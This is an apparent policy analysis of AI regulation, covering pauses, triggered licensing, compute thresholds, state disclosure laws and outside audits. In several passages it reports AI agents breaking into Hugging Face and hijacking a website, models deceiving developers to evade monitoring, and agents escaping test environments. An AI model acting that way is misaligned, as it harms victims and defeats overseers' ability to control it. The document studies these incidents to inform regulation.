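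Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this to 40%. He stresses that these are one scenario's assumptions, not estimates. He also assumes that a regulator will let customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

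If the company spends the compute taken from customers on safety research, much of it early, a 75% probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% probability falls to 14%. In both cases $H$ drops by roughly half. The size of that drop depends heavily on the assumption about what a pause would achieve, so the result is of little use to anyone who doubts that safety research is so productive.

It is also a weaker argument for slowing down than it first appears, because capability research keeps its full 50% in this scenario and every new capability arrives on schedule. The best policy that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. But if research takes more than about 64% of the company's compute, each cut causes less delay. The best policy in Gan's model then takes the extra compute from capability research, which would slow progress. In the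 first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. That figure includes free users, so its research share might still be below 64%.

Gan models a single company and represents a rival only by capping delay at 12 months. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because a very capable system that is still under control can help align its successors. When he instead assumes that the danger continues, a comparable policy leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. A few extra months of safety research help a great deal if they get humanity through a brief dangerous period, but very little if the danger never ends.

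### Unused hardware

A pause in research doesn't stop chip factories. If companies keep installing chips, they will be able to run larger experiments when the pause ends, and AI may then improve faster than it would have before the pause.

Gan's equations give a rough estimate of this effect. He assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A company that paused for the first 12 months of the takeoff would restart with four times as much compute and work twice as fast. It would then need about 11 months to finish instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end by only about five months. The fall from 75% to 40% does not include this effect, because for that figure Gan assumes that compute does not grow during the pause, as he does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

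A lasting limit avoids most of the hardware problem. If capability research got 5% of compute throughout, as it might under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, the takeoff would last about 33 months instead of 18, according to the same equations. Safety researchers could also use the new chips during a pause. The hardware problem is therefore a good argument against a short pause that ends all at once, but a much weaker one against pacing in general.

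Other critics fear the opposite, that a pause would make investment collapse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A large build-up of hardware and a collapse in investment can't both fully happen, since somebody has to pay for the chips. If investment did collapse, chips would still get better, so restarting would become cheaper over time. That supports Grace's view that a permanent halt is unlikely, although an international ban backed by strong institutions might last longer than a loss of confidence among investors.

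### If transformative AI is far away

Amodei asks what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

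Someone with long timelines can turn this argument against him. If transformative AI depends on methods that nobody has invented yet, researchers may look back on the models of 2026 as bacteria too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the economist Ege Erdil expects full automation in about 2040 and gives roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Both think that either figure justifies a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary. Another objection from their debate is that a pause now would come before the public understands what is at stake.

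Delay also harms people who need cures that AI might produce. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of an illness a few years before a cure appeared. For a patient in that position, a lost year is as irreversible as any harm that delay might prevent. In the inequality above, $\Delta$ may be close to zero if transformative AI is 20 years away, and then even a modest $D$ is too large to justify delay.

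How much a limit slows development depends on its design, however. A waiting period slows progress only as far as new models help to build their successors, so it would have little effect if they barely help. A threshold set well above today's capabilities would not restrict anyone until a company approached it. A full pause or a 5% limit on research would slow development from the first day, whatever the timeline.

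Supporters could also lose credibility, as forecasters do when a predicted event doesn't happen on time. Even a pause that worked could look unnecessary, because nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented. Supporters can reduce this risk by basing their case on past events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and by saying in advance what the extra time is supposed to achieve.

### If misalignment is not the main danger

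Slowing frontier development does little about the models criminals already have, including those behind the attacks of autumn 2026. A rule that reserved 70% of compute for customers might even make existing models cheaper for everyone, including attackers. But open models tend to match frontier models some months later, so slowing the frontier should delay the next generation of attackers' tools and give maintainers more time to fix software. This helps only if maintainers use the time and defenders can still get the best models.

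The main worry about structural risk is that a slowdown would favour whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer this objection because they would bind every frontier company and bring in outside evaluators. They would also give officials the power to block a company's models. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with that power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Minimum shares of compute would leave officials less discretion than a risk ceiling. A slowdown might give workers time to adjust before more capable models arrive, although minimum shares could also make existing models spread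 through the economy faster.

A company that slows down alone could lose its place to a less careful rival. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a company can limit that danger by making its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, who opposed such pauses, he proposes that one frontier company stop capability research on terms it sets for itself, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others don't follow. Irving argues that persuading companies to promise a joint pause isn't necessarily easier, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing. His plan has a milder version of the same difficulty, since the company must decide how long to wait before concluding that nobody has followed. If it gives up after a few months, it will have fallen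 somewhat behind its competitors, but its staff will have spent those months on alignment.

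## Rules that tighten or lapse as evidence arrives

Strict licensing does badly in one column of the invented table because the government has to adopt it before knowing which future it is in. The government could instead pass the licensing law now and leave it dormant until a trigger brings it into force. A trigger is an observable event chosen in advance to switch a rule on, tighten it or end it. Supporters of triggers want burdensome rules to apply only in the futures where they are needed. Irving's conditional pause is a private version of the idea, in which the restriction ends if rival companies don't follow.

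| | Short timelines, misalignment | Misuse | Long timelines, concentrated power | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator capacity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Strict licensing | 9 | 4 | −4 | 12 |
| Breaking up the largest developers | −5 | −3 | 8 | 14 |
| Licensing with a trigger | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, if the trigger fires too late | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Licensing with a trigger scores two points lower than immediate licensing in the misalignment future, because companies train without permits until the event occurs. But it scores 2 rather than −4 in the concentrated-power future, where the permits never take effect and so never protect today's leading companies. The 2 points come from watching those companies closely, which helps a little in any future. Triggered licensing has a lower maximum regret than any fixed policy. If the trigger comes too late, though, the government would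 have done better to build evaluator capacity.

Comparing expected values gives a similar answer. With misuse at 20% and misalignment at $p$, licensing is worth $2.4 + 5p$ if its trigger fires in time, which makes it the best of the four policies for any $p$ between about 19% and 60%. If the trigger fires late, licensing is worth $2.4 - p$, which is 0.6 less than capacity. If the trigger has a probability $q$ of firing in time, licensing beats capacity only when $pq$ is above 10%. An official who puts misalignment at 30% would therefore need a trigger that fires in time more than one time in three.

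### The parts of a rule

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make officials abandon plans built on long timelines. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Suppose a legislature tied a licence requirement to the automation of research. It would have to settle six things:

- The indicator is what somebody measures, here the share of AI research that AI systems do.
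- The threshold is the value that counts, here 50%.
- The measurer decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold. This could be a team of government evaluators with access to company records.
- The response is what changes, here that no company may train a more capable model without a permit.
- The deadline is how soon the response must follow, perhaps 30 days after the finding.
- The expiry is when the response ends, perhaps after two years unless the legislature renews it.

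Even the indicator is hard to define, since automating half of AI research could mean automating half the tasks or half the working hours. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise test, under which AI agents automate most of a company's research if losing them would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so anyone applying the test would have to estimate the effect.

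The expiry date matters because a false alarm can also trigger the permits. If they then became permanent, the policy would score −4 in the concentrated-power future, as ordinary licensing does. A false-alarm risk above one in six would push the policy's average regret in that future above 7, the maximum for capacity. An expiry date forces a vote on whether to keep the permits, but legislators may still make them permanent. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but it made permanent most of the Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005. A fixed date can also fall when the permits are most needed. A legislature could reduce that danger by ending the rule once the indicator has stayed below the threshold for a year, with a fixed date as a backstop.

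### Matching the evidence to the harm

Sarma and colleagues want security rules to be triggered by a demonstrated capability rather than a commercial release. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, so evaluators need access before the company sells it. They also need to know whether the ability makes much difference in practice, since an attacker may still face obstacles outside the computer. Labour policy can respond to what economists observe, such as job losses and falling wages, provided governments have already built the means of support.

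Sarma and colleagues also propose five kinds of indicator, each chosen because it bears on a dispute between forecasters.

| Area | What officials would watch | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scores on unfamiliar problems that memorised answers don't solve | Whether today's methods are enough |
| AI research | Share of the work that AI automates, and its part in finding new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
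| Economic value | Productivity, and whether companies adopt AI beyond pilot projects | How long economic change takes to follow a new ability |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still bring better models | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive abilities | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has become the ability to act |

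None of the five directly measures how much power a few companies hold, or whether AI systems pursue unintended goals. A government relying on them would have better triggers for misuse than for structural risk. For misalignment, it would know when a system could do great harm, but not whether the system was inclined to.

Sarma and colleagues would use these indicators to organise regular reassessment, not as automatic "trip wires". They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what a crossing means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Part of their evidence is that AI passed earlier milestones without much change in policy. But governments had not decided beforehand what they would do when a model passed a professional examination, so their inaction is weak evidence about laws that do contain a trigger. Officials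 who have promised only to reassess can also keep that promise without acting on what they find.

A more serious problem is that a threshold can prompt action too late. The thresholds in Clymer and colleagues' paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. One is the automation of most research. A higher one is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. The paper describes both as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safety practices it recommends would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for a threshold before starting would have most of them ready more than two years late. Protection against the theft of AI software by the best-equipped attackers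 is among the slowest to prepare.

Faster AI progress shortens the warning that a threshold provides. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold that it expects AI to cross two years before the danger arrives, based on the past pace of progress. If that pace then doubles, companies will have only one year to prepare. The trigger is therefore most likely to come too late if advanced AI arrives soon, which is when it matters most. One remedy is to have companies start the slow work, such as improving security, immediately or at a much lower threshold. The main trigger would then bring in only measures that take effect within days, such as a halt to new training runs.

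### A limit that moves with the regulator's knowledge

A dormant law leaves companies unrestricted until evidence triggers it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), by two economists at MIT, argues for the opposite default, a limit that applies from the start and changes as the regulator learns.

In their model, a company develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. At first, the company and the regulator are equally unsure which it is. The company learns privately during development and keeps deciding whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The regulator can charge the company according to how far development has gone. It applies maximin to the ways the company might learn, rather than to possible futures, by looking for the scheme of charges with the best guaranteed result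 however the company learns.

The best scheme is a fixed fee $\lambda$ up to a level of development $L$, and a prohibitive charge beyond it:

$$\phi(l) = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } l \leq L \\ +\infty & \text{if } l > L \end{cases}$$

Below the limit, taking another step doesn't raise the company's fee, so the fee doesn't distort its judgement about when to stop. If bad news persuades the company to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, because the company is always more eager to continue than the regulator is.

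The limit is meant for cases where the company is only mildly optimistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development to level $l$ is worth $l$ to both the company and the regulator if the technology is beneficial and $-l$ if it is harmful. The regulator also counts a public loss of $0.1l^2$ in the harmful case. A company that is 60% confident the technology is beneficial expects to gain $0.2l$, so it never wants to stop. With the same confidence, the regulator expects a gain of $0.2l - 0.04l^2$, which is highest at level 2.5 and negative beyond level 5.

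Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the worst case for the regulator can be a long period without a disaster. Each step without one raises the company's confidence just enough for it to continue, but not enough to justify the risk to the public. Under some assumptions about the two sides' preferences, the regulator's expected loss has no bound. A limit prevents this, as would a tax that rose steeply enough.

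If the regulator learns too, the best limit loosens as the regulator grows more confident and tightens as it grows more worried. The company's confidence alone should not change the limit, because the company would want to continue whether its grounds were strong or barely sufficient, and the regulator knows too little about how the company learns to design charges that reliably separate the two cases. In practice, a company's evidence could still change the limit if it convinced the regulator, which would need experts able to check it. This is a more specific argument for government expertise than the general value of knowing more.

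The result depends on several assumptions, and some fit AI better than others. One is that development is irreversible, which is reasonable for knowledge and for models that people have already downloaded. Another is that the company always wants to go further than the regulator, which is plausible when the public bears part of the harm. But the model has only one developer, so no rival can overtake it while it waits at the limit. The result also requires a regulator that can see how far development has gone and enforce the ban. Someone willing to put even rough probabilities on what companies will learn might reject the worst-case rule and choose a looser limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension, since their regulator uses probabilities for its own learning but not for the company's. The theorem supports a type of rule, but a government would still have to set the limit based on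 its own beliefs about benefits and harms.

### What companies did with their own triggers

AI companies have been experimenting with triggers since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve allowed the companies to revise their own commitments later.

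Anthropic, which published the first such policy, has kept some of its commitments, changed others and dropped the strictest. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it put stronger protections in place. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept those protections but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead, and a board member preferred flexible responses to binding commitments, although the purpose of deciding in advance is to be bound.

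Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report another reason for the change. Crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to like it more because its risk reports and public safety goals make the company more open. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and an earlier version had let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

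Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version removed that threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that fits two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. It also turned the obligation to make a safety case into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the research threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

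On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of the company's stock-market filings up to that point. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. It based the November decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

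A rule based on expected progress can take effect earlier than one based on test results, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic withheld some of its own, saying the information could help other developers. Even past progress was open to dispute. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the full report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. It thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold of 2 by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Such disputes are likely when a rule takes full effect at a single threshold. If requirements tightened in steps, less would depend on each measurement.

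The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at the threshold include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It had already finished one related task, an automated search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company was pausing general releases. The pause went further than Anthropic's policy required, so flexibility did not prevent a strong response. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

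The declaration may also have been easier to make because it no longer threatened the company with a pause. If so, companies measure themselves less honestly when the consequences are harsher, and a rule with serious consequences needs someone outside the company to do the measuring. Current law only partly meets that need. As METR notes, California requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In both cases the companies define the levels themselves. The capability thresholds in Amodei's proposed legislation would apply to every frontier company in the United States, which would answer the competitive argument for dropping the pause with respect to American rivals, but not Chinese ones.

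## Compute reporting and developer transparency

A rule triggered by an event is of little use if only the people it would restrict can see that event. Governments can find out what is happening inside AI companies by testing models themselves or by requiring developers to disclose it. Disclosure is cheaper, and California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws requiring it.

Amodei explains that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because the risks were still too unclear for more detailed rules. Rules written in advance might have missed the worst dangers, whereas disclosures would help lawmakers decide what to regulate later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's law on similar grounds.

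### Estimating training compute

Most of these laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. The standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

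Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 9.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just under a threshold of $10^{26}$. If the developer then used 5% more compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the total would pass $10^{26}$. Whether the law covers this model therefore depends on whether later training counts.

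Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case $N$ includes only those in use. An inspector who doubts a company's figures can also estimate compute from the hardware. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second in training, so 50,000 of them running for 60 days do about $10^{26}$. A company that wanted to hide a large training run would have to falsify both its training and hardware records so that they agreed.

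### Four sets of rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US Commerce Department about their largest training runs, the results of safety tests and how they protected their models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the Act's compute threshold, and to record how much compute they used.

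California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's counterpart is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Duties since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold in operations | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
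| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | None set | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both state laws count reinforcement learning and other later training towards the threshold. They reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must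 also send the state, normally every three months, confidential summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

New York requires slightly more. A company's framework must describe its practices "in detail", and large developers must register, name their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them.

Neither law requires a developer to report how much compute it used, since the threshold only determines who is covered. New York could probably require this without new legislation, because its office can decide what else a registration must contain.

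Other states have taken up similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### What disclosure has revealed so far

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from companies and the press, not from these laws. OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local found that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

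The state's explanation, which Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports for the Hugging Face case, is that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
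- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was physically injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also means that if a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless somebody got hurt. RAISE uses the same wording, so its shorter deadline wouldn't help. Officials relying on these laws might therefore never hear about the kind of theft by China that Lifland and colleagues warn of.

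Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but the two state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover the theft of a model. In November Ziosi and colleagues still listed incident reporting among the parts of California's system that need strengthening.

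Other officials had no report to rely on, so they had to ask OpenAI for information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded it (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's first annual summary of reported incidents is due from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. If the definitions don't change, both summaries could be nearly empty after a year like 2026.

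### Who checks the companies

Twelve companies had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. The law mainly made large developers liable for breaking their own promises, but it does not set the standard those promises must meet. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

A public dispute tested this arrangement within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. The dispute shows a perverse incentive, because a company that makes few or vague promises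 has less to fear from the law. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even if a violation is found, the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

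Transparency therefore depends in large part on whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model was evading its monitors would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not warnings about dangers that are legal. RAISE has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors as well as employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

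Regulators are also short of staff. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before its law takes effect, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November the state's attorney general created a separate AI unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly filings could become a formality if nobody analyses them. An office with few experts faces this danger, which is a good reason to hire some before requiring more reporting.

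### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take $10^{26}/3^5$, or about $4 \times 10^{23}$, in five years. That is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At $2.50 per hour for an H100, the computing cost would drop from about $170 million to about $700,000, even if chips got no better.

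*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI and academic co-authors, gives the best-known estimate of the rate. It found that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over that range, an ability that first took $10^{26}$ operations would need between $2 \times 10^{22}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ five years later. The present rate may be faster. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate. That estimate covers more than efficiency, but if efficiency were also improving twice as fast, the same fall in compute would take two and a half years instead of five.

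Whether to lower the threshold each year depends on the threat model. A model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous when better models exist, so a rule against misuse should lower its threshold as that ability becomes cheaper to develop. By 2031 such a rule would cover university laboratories and small start-ups. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the most capable systems would want the threshold to rise as frontier training runs grow, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

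California has in effect chosen a definition that moves with the frontier. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year so that the definition applies to models "at the frontier", even though, according to the law's own findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

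Training compute also doesn't account for some of what makes a model capable. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of those answers takes only $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. If the larger model had 400 billion parameters, producing those tokens would take another $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations (two per parameter for each token). Counting both would bring the total to just over $10^{25}$, above the EU's threshold but still below SB 53's.

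Training compute totals also exclude compute used after training. A developer can give a finished model longer to reason about each problem, or run thousands of copies that work together. Either can make the system much more capable without adding to its training total.

Models used only inside a company cause the most trouble if advanced AI comes soon. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a risk summary when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a purely internal model never needs one. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. The confidential quarterly summaries are meant for such cases, but three months is a long time between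 reports if AI has started to speed up its own development.

A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would probably stay useful longer than one based on a single training run. It would apply to everything a company above the threshold does, including internal models, distilled models and heavy use of compute after training. It would still miss a small group that copied a dangerous ability cheaply.

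### What officials could do with the information

The main benefit of reporting against misuse is early notice. If a developer reports that its next model is much better at finding software flaws, a cyber agency can warn hospitals and software maintainers before the release. Officials can also guess when cheaper models will have the same ability. But the attackers of autumn 2026 used cheap open models and illegally resold access, so officials could not have identified them from any large American developer's reports.

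Disclosure could achieve most on misalignment, because the evidence is inside the companies. A regulator who received reports of near misses from every frontier developer could see whether agents were escaping their test environments more often, and whether one company's fix had worked at another. The reports could also set off a trigger tied to the automation of AI research, although none of the four sets of rules explicitly requires figures on automation. To enforce the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, officials would also need to know how each company divides its compute.

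Figures like these would also help with concentrated power by showing whether one company was pulling far ahead, perhaps in secret. In a joint statement in Asterisk, rival forecasters wanted information about capability trends to reach the public quickly. State law falls short of that because incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public-records laws. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it leaves the public dependent on a government that might itself want the power. Publishing totals for the whole industry would be a reasonable compromise. None of this would help officials much in tracking lost jobs, for which they need labour statistics.

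### How disclosure could backfire

Disclosure could speed up the race between AI developers. A company that learns a rival has automated most of its research may cut back on safety work to catch up, as some models of racing predict. A foreign government might react the same way. However, companies already advertise their progress to customers and investors, so a confidential report to a regulator adds little to what rivals know. Publishing detailed figures on automation is riskier, but officials could delay their release or publish only industry totals.

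Reports can also expose secrets. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to keep the full text for five years. The confidential summaries could be a bigger problem, because a state office that holds them for every frontier developer would attract hackers. Narayan suggests that states share reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More experts could then see them, but they could also leak from more places. Regulators can limit the damage from a leak by collecting only summaries of risks and incidents, and leaving training methods and model parameters with the companies.

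The burden on small developers is slight for now. A developer that can spend over $100 million on a training run can afford to write a report, and frontier developers below the revenue limit have to provide only incident reports and basic information about each release. The burden would grow if legislators lowered the compute threshold to keep up with misuse and left the duties the same.

The risk of false reassurance is harder to dismiss. A published framework can look like proof of safety when it only describes what a company intends to do. Politicians may also treat a weak law as sufficient. ARI fears this outcome at the federal level, where SB 53 could become the national standard. If Congress also barred states from passing stricter laws, disclosure would leave the country less protected than it might otherwise have been. The best precaution is probably to write disclosure laws that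 allow stricter ones.

### Monitoring cloud customers

A group that secretly trains a model on rented chips won't appear in developers' reports. To find such groups, a government could require cloud companies to identify their customers and report large training runs. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to draft such rules for foreign customers, but the department had not finished them when the order ended.

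This policy is much more intrusive, and the burden it imposes depends on the compute threshold. A run of $10^{26}$ operations needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so a cloud company could report every such customer without looking closely at anyone else. A run of $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations needs 1,000 chips for about 12 days. Many ordinary businesses rent that many chips for that long, and the provider would have to inspect their work to tell a training run from a weather forecast. A criminal could also split the job among several providers or use one abroad.

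Monitoring compute customers at a high threshold protects privacy but finds mostly large companies that the government already knows about. Monitoring at a low threshold could find more dangerous customers, but it would also create a record of who is computing what, which a later government could abuse. It may be worthwhile during a pause, when hidden training runs would matter most, and legislators could write it to take effect only after a specified trigger and to expire on a set date. It should be kept separate from ordinary disclosure, because people can have good reasons to oppose one and accept the other.

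### Verdict for the six cases

Disclosure by large developers is close to a no-regret policy. It costs little, and its one serious risk is false reassurance, which depends on what legislators do afterwards. The benefits are small under current state laws, but they would be larger if developers had to report near misses, thefts of models and the automation of their own research, including for models they never release. The verdicts below cover disclosure alone, not the monitoring of cloud customers.

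| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Helps a little. Defenders get some warning of new abilities, but many attackers use models outside the rules. | Helps a good deal if reports are fast and cover near misses and internal models. Helps little as the state laws stand. | Helps a little. Officials can see who is pulling ahead if they collect figures on compute and automation. |
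| Long timelines | Helps less each year under a fixed threshold, as dangerous abilities become cheap to train. | Helps. Years of incident reports would improve later rules, provided legislators keep the definitions up to date. | Helps a little. The figures would support competition policy but reveal almost nothing about jobs. |

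## Mandatory evaluations and outside audits

A developer's report about its own model is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the developer usually chooses those tests, runs them and judges the results. Governments can bring in outsiders in several ways, which people often group together as "mandatory testing". They can fund evaluators, so that more people outside the companies know how to test a model. They can require developers to let qualified testers examine their models. Or they can let a regulator block a release based on the testers' findings.

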